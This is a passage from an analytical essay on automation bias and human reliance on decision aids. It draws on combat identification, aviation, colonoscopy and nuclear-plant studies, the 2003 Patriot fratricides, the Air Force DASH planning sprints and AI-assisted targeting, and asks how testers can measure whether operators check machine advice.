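| Sceptical team | 30% | 90% | 75.8 | 72.6 |
| Always obeys | 100% | 0% | 80 | 60 |
| Never obeys | 0% | 100% | 70 | 70 |

With the better aid, the sceptical team does worse than the trusting one because it rejects 17 of the aid's 24 corrections. Its members may look careful, and they do keep about 13 of the 14 right answers that the aid contradicts. If the aid's accuracy drops to 60%, perhaps because the images come from new terrain, the trusting team does worse than it would without any aid.

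Either team could look good or bad in a test, depending on how accurate the aid was that week. The two shares measure the team's habits separately from the aid's accuracy, although those habits may also change once people notice that the aid has got worse. Both shares count only cases in which the operator and the aid disagree. A highly accurate aid rarely gives wrong advice, which is one reason testers plant some to see how operators respond.

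### Good advice that goes unused

Researchers call relying too much on an imperfect aid "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". Disuse can lead to as many wrong decisions as misuse, but it is easy to overlook. A crash after a false alarm leads to an investigation, but nobody investigates rejected advice such as the 17 corrections that the sceptical analysts turned down.

Experience with AI can affect whether people rely on its advice too much or too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) set out a theory of how knowledge of AI affects people's use of it in national security decisions. In a preregistered experiment, they gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to be averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among those with a little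 more knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and whether the researchers described the aid as highly competent also mattered.

The participants were members of the public, so the results are better evidence of the tendencies recruits may arrive with than of how trained crews behave. They suggest that giving a whole force the same correction would be a mistake. A warning against over-reliance might help someone who has used a few AI tools but lead a complete beginner to reject good advice.

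Active-duty Army aviators showed a different problem in a U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). The 17 aviators managed four tasks at once, including tracking a target and handling communications. In each of four trials of about five minutes, they could switch on automation for any task or accept a prompt to do so. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

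The aviators used the better and poorer versions of the automation about equally. Calibrated users would normally use the better version more, so these aviators may have used the poorer one too much, the better one too little, or both. More use was associated with higher task scores, by about one point for each 10% increase. Their ratings of their trust in the automation did not predict how much they used it. They were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high, but using the automation did not make the work feel easier.

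This result contradicts the link between trust and reliance found in the combat identification experiments. The study was small, and five minutes may be too short to learn how reliable the automation is. The automation also took over tasks, whereas a decision-support system only advises. Still, the result is a reason not to infer crews' behavior from the trust they report.

An operator can underestimate a system's reliability and still stop checking it, perhaps because the system seems to have taken over the job of monitoring. The students in Skitka's study guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

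### What the usual remedies do

The easiest remedy is to tell operators that an aid makes mistakes, but Skitka's experimenters did so without much success. Giving the aid's true reliability worked better in the combat identification studies. Bryant reports that showing it with a graphic that faded as reliability fell improved sensitivity. Combining the reliability information with the identification, instead of showing it separately, led to more appropriate reliance.

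A reliability figure depends on the conditions in which it was measured. A display that shows "90%" because the aid did well on test recordings would mislead a crew on a quiet patrol, where two thirds of alarms are false. To be useful, the display would have to account for how common threats are on that mission, which is often unknown.

Another remedy is to show operators more about how the aid works or reaches its advice. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people used an automated aid more accurately when it was more transparent. Feedback intended to calibrate their trust did not help, either by itself or when added to transparency. An explanation can help an operator judge a piece of advice, but it can't help when the aid misses something, because there is then no advice to explain.

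Training has a similar gap. In a second experiment, Skitka assigned 144 students to 48 one-person and 48 two-person crews, and gave each crew one of three kinds of training. Some crews learned that they could verify the aid's directives, some that they must, and some also learned about errors of commission and omission and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

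Learning about the errors reduced the number of wrong directives that students followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they still followed 43% of them. Neither the instruction that they must verify nor the word on the screen reduced the number significantly. None of the training reduced errors of omission. Alberdi (2009) warns that training and changes in procedure, the favoured responses, do not address every cause of what looks like over-reliance, and that the term itself can lead people to the wrong remedy because several mechanisms can produce the same error. For example, a pilot who has stopped scanning needs different help from one who saw the launcher but believed the detector instead.

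If a little knowledge of AI makes people more prone to automation bias, as Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest, a short introductory course might turn sceptics into over-users. Their study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it does not show that a course would have this effect. But it gives testers a reason to measure reliance after training instead of assuming that training improved it.

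Two-person crews in Skitka's experiment made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. The co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems while monitoring the aircraft, much as a real co-pilot has other duties, and they might have caught more errors with nothing else to do. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this may reflect the kind of pilot they were, and a commander cannot make pilots feel accountable just by announcing that someone will review the flight.

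In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, airliners, and Army and Navy air defence, and recommend combining training, design and processes. A combination seems sensible because each remedy was only partly effective in the experiments. It still needs its own test, because a display that makes operators more cautious and a course that warns them against the aid could together lead them to reject good advice.

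Requiring operators to commit to a first judgement before they see the aid's answer directly targets errors of omission. Skitka's students could catch the missed events, since those without an aid found 97% of them. Making operators look first should restore some of that vigilance, and it would also provide the record needed for the two measures of reliance.

Examining everything before seeing the advice takes time and attention. When the aid's prompts were correct, the students who had it responded correctly to 94% of events, while those without it responded correctly to 82% of the same events. An operator who must examine everything first loses part of that gain. A radiologist with a scan on the screen has time to do this, but a pilot with seconds to avoid a missile does not. People may also defend their first judgement, which would protect them from wrong advice but make them slower to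 accept a good correction.

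## How attention, skill and crew roles change with use

Skitka's students used their aid for a little over an hour, but a squadron may fly with the same detector for ten years, and some of the detector's effects take that long to develop. From the first flight, a mark on the display changes where a pilot looks. After a few weeks without trouble, the crew may watch less carefully for what the detector could miss. Crews probably take months to lose the skill of finding launchers by eye, and headquarters may take years to change who flies in the helicopter and what they train for.

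### What a cue hides

A cue is a mark that shows an operator where to look, such as an arrow on a visor or a box around a vehicle. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested cues on eight military and eight civilian participants. In a virtual reality room, the participants searched pictures of hilly terrain for hidden tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed to half of the targets and became a lock-on symbol once the target was in view. Some scenes also contained a nuclear device, and the experimenters had told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else.

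The cues helped participants find the targets they expected, but drew their attention away from the unexpected nuclear device. Cueing was not the only reason they missed it, because participants generally found expected targets more easily, whatever their priority. They noticed unexpected targets more often when the display tied its symbols to places in the terrain than when it kept the symbols at a fixed spot on the screen.

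In this narrowing of attention, called attentional tunnelling, the pilot is so busy with an alarm, which may well be right, that he misses a second launcher on the other side. This differs from relying on an aid's silence, where no alarm has sounded.

Whether the aid helps a crew overall depends on what share of threats it marks. In an invented example, crews find 70% of launchers by eye. With a detector, they find 90% of the launchers it marks but only 50% of those it doesn't. If it marks 80% of launchers, crews find 82% overall. If the enemy brings in a new type and the detector marks only 40%, they find 66%, fewer than without the detector. A test that counted only marked targets would show 90% in both cases, so it could not settle whether the aid helps.

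A more reliable aid may make tunnelling worse. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people noticed unexpected targets next to a cued object more often when the cues were partly reliable. They may have kept looking around because they knew the cues could be wrong. If so, testers using an unreliable prototype could see less tunnelling than squadrons will with the finished product.

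Later experiments with soldiers confirm the benefit of cues more clearly than the cost. Graybeal reported a US Army experiment in which soldiers searched scenes with perfect cues, with cues that pointed slightly to one side of the threat, and with no cues. Cues helped substantially, though less when they were imprecise. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers searched a virtual environment for people and identified them. Automatic detection helped them most at night.

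In that second experiment, the software did not label anyone as hostile or friendly, but it was more likely to detect hostile people in some conditions and friendly people in others. The soldiers' threshold for identifying a marked person varied with this bias. A tool designed only to detect people can therefore affect whom soldiers take for an enemy, and a tester who checked only its detection rate would miss this effect.

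*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) analysed data from 40 soldiers who guarded a virtual checkpoint. As a single soldier walked towards them among civilians, they had to decide from his camouflage whether he was a friend or an enemy, and also report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. The approaching soldier was marked with a box in one block of trials, marked with a soft glow in another, and unmarked in a third. Both kinds of mark also appeared on about a third of the civilians, as false alarms.

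The researchers thought that marking people with a soft glow instead of a box might leave soldiers more attention for the windows. The choice of mark made little difference to detection, identification or awareness of the surroundings, and soldiers liked the glow less. With the box, they made their decision when the approaching soldier was 25 metres away on average, slightly closer than the 27.7 metres without any mark. The marks did not clearly reduce their errors.

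This doesn't refute the earlier finding. The soldiers at the checkpoint knew that somebody might appear in a window, because reporting it was one of their tasks, whereas the nuclear device was unexpected. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis, again found that informative cues impaired the search for uncued targets, on an ordinary display and in virtual reality. Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something in plain view because attention is elsewhere.

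Unexpected targets are hard to reuse in tests because a crew that has met one will look for the next. Each crew can therefore provide only one or two good observations of tunnelling, however many missions it flies.

### Watching a system that usually works

An aid can also reduce operators' attention to the task as a whole, because there seems to be less to watch. Researchers often study this by varying the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does. In a helicopter, for example, a basic detector would show radar signals, a more automated system would also classify them, a still more automated one would recommend a turn, and the most automated would turn the helicopter itself.

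More automation is expected to improve performance while the system works but worsen it when the system fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments to test it. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from 1 (the result always rose with automation) to −1 (it always fell).

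| Result | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. The team ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so the correlations show direction and consistency but not size, and a correlation of −0.34 could go with either a small loss or a disastrous one.

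Operators tended to perform worse after a failure when the automation had gone beyond analysing information to recommending or choosing an action. The correlation was −0.90 across the six experiments that included this step, but only two of them appear to have measured manual performance after a failure, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks. Choosing an action oneself seems to help a person keep track of the situation. If so, a detector that shows where a launcher is would leave the crew better prepared for a breakdown than one that displays an instruction to turn left.

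Critics also made the broader objection that most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. While the automation worked, results in these four ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that it changed with automation.

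Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the effect on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), in which licensed nuclear power plant crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with more automation. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

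Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most serious was that a valve in the plant had failed, while the automation, a computer system that guided crews through procedures, kept working. More help from a working aid could well make a broken valve easier to deal with, but that is little evidence of what happens when the aid itself breaks.

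They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, because crews were asked how important various readings were, not what the readings were at that moment. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study had no measure of routine performance and used only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, as the theory predicts.

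In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and his colleagues consider the question open for real workplaces, which seems fair because the student experiments show that the effect can occur, but not how strongly it affects professionals, and a null result from a few crews can't rule it out.

The argument about the valve is useful to testers whichever side is right, because different emergencies test different things. Testers can make a launcher appear without warning to see whether a working detector helps a crew in trouble, and shut the detector off in mid-flight to see whether the crew can manage without it. A team that stages only enemy surprises might find that crews cope well with emergencies, but it wouldn't learn how they cope with losing the detector.

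All of these experiments were too short to show habits forming. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Ian Reagan and colleagues gave 20 volunteers cars with driving assistance for about a month. Half had a system that could keep the car in the centre of its lane as well as control its speed. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using their phones or taking both hands off the wheel.

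The sample was only ten drivers, and the lane-centring system steers the car rather than just advising the driver. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation as mixed, both on workload and on how often drivers look away from the road. This may be because researchers measured drivers at different points in their experience with the system. A driver who is still nervous about the system may watch the road closely on the first day but be reading messages four weeks later.

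### Whether skill fades

A lost skill takes longer to recover than lost attention, which a crew can regain as soon as somebody reminds it. The best-known evidence that AI can erode a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the live video, and the doctor decides how to respond. A common measure of a doctor's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

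In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy. The study looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795) in the three months before the tool arrived and 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

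Budzyń's team compared records from before and after AI was introduced, rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without it, so other changes between the two periods could have contributed to the drop in detection. The patients may have differed, detection may vary with the season, or it may already have been falling. The drop remained after statistical adjustment (the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower), but researchers can adjust only for factors they have recorded.

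Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill but got used to waiting for marks on the screen, and so searched less actively when there were none. A doctor who is searching less actively may need only a reminder that the AI is off, while one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs practice.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to the idea that the habit is temporary. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Polyps are growths that include adenomas, and counting them doesn't require a laboratory.

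| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors found more with AI. After they stopped using it, neither group's results differed significantly from before. Pedersen and his colleagues attribute the contrast with the Polish results to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when they were measured, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a bad habit may have had time to wear off.

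But the trial does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes odds 24% lower than before. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that would be a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The inexperienced doctors reached the last phase almost two years, on average, after their first colonoscopy in the study, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some damage from the AI. Some of them also performed very few procedures in that phase, in one case only 14.

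Two other studies suggest that using AI does not reduce skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Okumura's group, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady for three years after AI was introduced, and those who were already good at it improved faster. That study has the same weakness, since three years of practice could mask a decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with and without AI and reported better quality measures in the later work of those trained with it, but it included only six doctors.

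One observational study found a worrying drop, and later studies have neither reproduced it nor ruled it out. This is enough reason for a squadron getting a new detector to measure how well its crews find launchers before the detector arrives, and to check again every few months by switching it off on a training flight. Without the first measurement, the squadron won't be able to tell later whether crews have lost a skill or never had it.

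### When the organisation changes the crew

Other changes come from decisions at headquarters. Suppose each of the squadron's helicopters carries an observer who looks for launchers from the open door. Once the detector has worked well for a year, headquarters may decide that the observer is no longer worth the weight and the salary. It may also move training hours from visual search to the display. Each decision is reasonable if the detector works, but together they remove the observer and weaken the search skills that the crew would need if the detector failed.

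Crew changes also affect the comparison between flying with the detector and without it. In the detector's first year, a crew that switched it off performed as it had before the detector arrived. Two years after losing its observer, the crew would perform worse than that with the detector off. Comparing flights with the detector on and off would then show a very large difference, but part of it would come from the observer's absence.

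Crew members also talk to each other differently. When an observer called out a direction, the pilot could ask what he had seen, but the pilot can't question a detector. If only the co-pilot can see the display, the pilot has to rely on the co-pilot's description of it. Jamieson and Skraaning met this problem when they worked on concepts for highly automated nuclear plants. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels of automation about whether one operator should deal with the automation or the whole crew should share the task.

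Rules about who may overrule a system can also change with experience. The same two researchers cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that first had their pilots follow fixed levels of automation. With experience, the airlines dropped these levels and let pilots choose the combination of functions that suited the situation. A test of the pilots' work under the original rules would have become outdated even with no change to the aircraft.

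### Patriot in 2003

The American Patriot air defence system shows how much such decisions can matter in combat. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its software tracks objects in the air and classifies them as aircraft or various kinds of missile, based partly on how they move. In semi-automatic mode, it recommends targets and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which goes beyond decision support.

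On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but no one was hurt.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery sent a radio query that should make a friendly aircraft identify itself, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

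Some of the causes lay in the equipment. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery and knew less about the aircraft overhead.

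The Army's training of the crew also contributed. It had emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. The crew had practised recognising generic threats but not those particular to Iraq, and had not been trained to spot false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Patriot had done well against ballistic missiles, engaging nine of them. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. If the software misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms for nine real ones. The board criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and its reliance on operators trained to trust the software.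 It called for more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training to make that possible.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the incidents for the Army and wrote about them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He traced the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and leaders had made years earlier. Automation had made the operators supervisors of a mostly automatic process, but the Army kept drilling them in fixed routines. He argued that supervising the process well takes more expertise, because a supervisor has to recognise the rare case when the software is wrong. Hawley also reported that misclassified tracks had appeared in operational tests long before the war, and that neither the software nor the training had dealt with them properly.

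Better training might not have saved the Tornado. The aircraft gave no sign of being friendly, and the soldiers below thought they had a minute to live. Soldiers trained to doubt the system might also have hesitated over a real missile. But the software's classification errors and the soldiers' habit of trusting its classifications without enough checking made each other worse, and either might have been harmless alone.

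### What a two-week test can catch

Two weeks are long enough to observe tunnelling if the missions include threats that the aid doesn't mark and the crews don't expect. They may be too short to observe the kind of disengagement that developed during the month-long driving study, and are too short for comparisons like the three-month ones in Poland.

A two-week trial may be too short for crews to see the system fail. If a detector breaks down on one flight in 100 and each crew flies 20 missions, 82% of the crews will finish having benefited from the detector without ever having to handle a breakdown. Testers can arrange failures deliberately, but a crew that first used the detector ten days ago still remembers how to fly without it, and could handle the same failure much worse after two years of use.

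New users can make a system look better or worse than it is. They may use it clumsily while they learn the display, watch it more closely than they will later, or benefit from it more than experts do. In Norway, the AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors but showed no benefit for the experienced ones, so results from either group alone would not have applied to a hospital that employs both.

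Using unusually expert crews, such as instructors or test pilots, biases test results in a different way. They learned to find launchers by eye long before the detector existed, so they will probably cope well when it fails. The squadron's future pilots may never have flown without it and may cope less well.

A test team can't wait ten years to find out how those pilots will do, but it can imitate some of the later conditions now. It can fly some missions without the door observer, if headquarters is likely to remove that seat. It can train a few new pilots with the detector from the start, then switch it off and compare these pilots with others who trained without it, much as Orzeszko and colleagues did with doctors. It can also bring the same crews back after three months of ordinary use. A return visit costs more than an extra day of testing in the first fortnight, but the extra day would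 only show again how crews behave when the detector is new.

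## How faster planning changes what commanders choose and check

Unlike a detector, which leaves planning to the crew, a planning tool can give a commander several routes or a list of targets before anybody on the staff has worked one out. The staff's job then shifts from making plans to judging them. An officer who spends twenty minutes building a plan learns which roads to rule out and why. If the tool supplies the plan, he has to work that out afterwards, if there is time.

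### A route already on the screen

An experiment with airline pilots shows how a suggestion can affect the search for alternatives. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) randomly assigned 30 pilots to three versions of a tool for changing an aircraft's route in mid-flight, with ten pilots using each. In the first version, the pilot sketched routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes. In the second, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route that met them. The third automatically proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. Pilots could sketch their own routes with all three versions.

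In the first of four cases, thunderstorms blocked the planned route. One pilot with the sketching version drew two detours, one to the north and one to the south. While drawing the southern one, he thought the storm might move further south than forecast, so he adjusted the route. He then compared the two and chose the northern one. A pilot with the second version asked the computer for a route and got a northern one, which he said was "about what I would have in mind". He checked it for turbulence and rain, compared it with the original route and accepted it, apparently without working out a southern route. A pilot with the third version already had the northern route on the screen and began by evaluating it.

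The first two pilots both went north, so a record of their routes would show no difference between them. But the first pilot had considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong, so he would have had a second route ready if the northern one had closed an hour later.

The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, which led it to suggest a poor route in the third case. The researchers wanted to know whether pilots who saw the suggestion first would also treat the forecast as certain and forget what they knew about forecasts. Over the whole study, Layton and colleagues concluded that the design of the tool strongly influenced how pilots thought and how well they did. They had asked the pilots to think aloud, and used the recordings to explain how features of the tool affected which routes pilots explored and chose. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, but the researchers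 found no apparent relationship between experience and performance.

The tool's flaw was ordinary. Smith, McCoy and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that the knowledge built into such a tool is likely to be incomplete for any complex real-world task.

Suggestions can also improve a search. In the second case, the researchers expected some pilots who sketched their own routes to overlook headwinds to the south and choose a slower detour. A program that searches every route won't skip one because of fatigue. The study was small, and each pilot spent only about an hour and a half on the cases after training, so it can't show whether pilots learn over months when to distrust the tool.

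### The Air Force's planning sprints

In 2025, the US Air Force tested faster planning in the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), three two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Small teams of programmers wrote tools for air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces during a battle. A follow-up event in May 2026, called MASH, combined the three kinds of tool.

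| Event | What the tools did | Main result that officials reported |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Worked out possible actions against an object, such as attack or rescue | Average decision time fell sevenfold |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | 30 times more recommendations, in under 10 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drew up whole courses of action | Up to 90% faster, with 97% of the best tool's plans valid |
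| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Faster decisions, with no figures yet |

The first sprint has the clearest description. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a simulated combat scenario with their usual tools. They then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. Teams using the software took a seventh of the time on average. The software also responded to more than twice as many "dilemmas" as people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions.

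Some of the gain may have come from practice, because everybody used the new tools second. By the end, the battle managers also knew more about the software than officers who receive it later would, because they had sat with the programmers and suggested changes to the display. Henley writes that staff instructed the operators and that the tools needed little training, but doesn't say whether anyone told the operators where the tools were likely to go wrong. Perhaps nobody knew yet, because programmers wrote many of the tools during the exercise, according to the news site Breaking Defense.

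Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the work, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error". If he meant the rate of errors, software that produces three times as many valid solutions also produces three times as many wrong ones that someone has to find.

For the second sprint, seven teams built tools that choose the best weapon for a target. Officials told the government technology publication MeriTalk that, according to preliminary figures, the tools produced recommendations in under 10 seconds and generated 30 times more of them. The comparison was with teams made up only of people, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*.

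In the third sprint, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with seven teams on full courses of action, such as the route, escorts, refuelling and timing for a bomber's attack. According to the official account on DVIDS, the military's media service, people typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The machines took less than a minute and were "up to 90% faster", and the best of them reached 97% validity.

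The comparison favours the software by setting the best tool against typical human performance. A fair comparison would set the best tool against the best people, or the average tool against average people. The speed figures also don't quite match, since going from 19 minutes to under one minute is a cut of about 95%, not 90%. The 90% may refer to a different comparison.

The validity figure is harder to interpret because the official account omits who judged the plans and what standard they used. If the judges mainly checked fuel, timing and distance, software would do well because it calculates those things. An experienced officer might still reject a plan that passed all of those checks if an enemy could easily guess it. The judges may also have known which plans came from a machine, which could have affected their ratings. The battle managers' score of 48% is low for professionals, perhaps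 because the scenarios were very hard or covered space and cyber problems outside their usual work.

Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part, called some of the tools' output "about 80% solutions" that made a good foundation. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News that the tools were "not perfect" but that operators wanted them right away. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the third sprint's development work, said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from the AI. But a plan based only on true facts can still fail, for example because it requires more fuel than is available, and even the best tool's plans were invalid 3% of the time.

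The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects manually, for example by declaring an airfield closed. Weather exposed the flaw in the pilots' tool in 1994, and the 97% figure is weak evidence of how well a plan would work if a storm moved.

In May 2026, MASH combined the three tasks, using one tool to identify objects, a second to match forces to them, and a third to produce courses of action. Members of the Space Force also took part. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that analysts were still working on the data in July, and that Ohlund said early trends were similar to the previous gains in speed.

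The separate sprints could not show how errors accumulate when tools are chained together. If each of three tools were right 97% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the whole chain would be right only 91% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). The last tool could also make an early error look convincing. If the first tool misidentifies a fuel truck as a missile launcher, the others may produce an otherwise excellent strike plan based on that error.

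### Did the commanders choose differently?

The published DASH figures cover the teams' speed, the number of options they had and how many of those were valid. They do not show which option an officer picked, how many the officer looked at first, or what the officer would have done without the tool. A commander given thirty times more recommendations could choose a bold plan that nobody on the staff would have thought of, or could just as easily take the first one on the list.

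Ohlund argues that more options keep choices open, because a machine explores many courses of action, the force carries out only some of them, and the rest remain available if the situation changes. This is a good answer to the worry that fast tools make commanders commit too early, provided somebody looks at the unused options. Nguyen's account is closer to what happened to the pilots. She said that the AI "gave us a solid starting point to build from", and people who build from a starting point tend to end up near it. Testing whether that happened in Las Vegas would require comparing final plans made with and without the tool.

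DASH therefore gives good reason to think that software can speed up planning, but very little evidence on how it changes plans. The small 1994 study still provides more evidence on that, because it recorded what each pilot considered.

### What happens to the time saved

Suppose a headquarters has an hour to choose a plan, and its staff needs 19 minutes to make one. The staff can make three plans in 57 minutes, leaving three minutes to compare them, although it will have checked much of each plan while making it. A tool that takes one minute per plan produces the same three in three minutes, leaving the staff 57 minutes to examine them, or 19 minutes for each.

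The staff keeps that extra time for checking only if the commander keeps the one-hour deadline and the same number of plans. If the tool produces 90 plans in the same three minutes, the staff has 57 minutes left to check them, or 38 seconds for each. If the commander asks for three plans but wants a decision in five minutes, the staff has two minutes left, or 40 seconds for each. The software is the same in all three cases, and the commander's orders determine whether the staff checks more carefully than before or hardly at all.

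A short formula gives the time available:

minutes per check = reviewers × 60 / items per hour

Six reviewers who split 12 plans an hour have 30 minutes for each plan. If a new tool raises the flow to 360 plans an hour, they have one minute. To keep 30 minutes per plan, the headquarters would need 180 reviewers or would have to leave most plans unread.

A more accurate tool can still produce more bad plans if it also produces many more plans. If a staff makes 100 plans and 48% are valid, 52 are bad. If a tool makes 3,000 plans and 97% are valid, 90 are bad. (These figures combine the output of one sprint with the accuracy of another, so they only illustrate the point.) The share of bad plans falls from about one in two to one in 33, which is a great improvement, but the remaining bad plans are harder to spot because a reviewer who has just approved thirty good plans in a row is likely to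 expect the next to be good too.

The formula gives an optimistic average, because reviewers need breaks, some plans take longer than others, and work arrives in bursts. It also doesn't measure how well reviewers use the time. Still, a tester can calculate the average before any crew arrives, and if it is 40 seconds for a check that takes ten minutes, staff won't be able to check every plan in full.

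### A thousand targets in a day

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI. The main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that finds possible targets in satellite images and other intelligence. Anthropic's AI model Claude, also a decision-support system, helps planners sort the information and set priorities.

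Hitting a thousand targets in 24 hours means hitting a new one every 86 seconds on average. That interval doesn't measure how long anyone had to check each target, because many people work in parallel and staffs can prepare targets days or years before a war. The table applies the formula to two invented schedules, with reviewers on duty day and night.

| Reviewers at work at any time | All 1,000 checks within 24 hours | The same checks spread over 10 days |
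|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes each | 14 minutes each |
| 10 | 14 minutes each | 2.4 hours each |
| 50 | 72 minutes each | 12 hours each |

The time for a check could therefore be anywhere from a minute and a half to half a day. If an analyst, an imagery specialist and a lawyer must each approve a target, they share the time shown in the table. Working out the real figure requires knowing how many people checked the list and when they began, and the US military has published neither.

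The best available account of the preparation for the attack on Iran is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials, some directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They said that in past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, including how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

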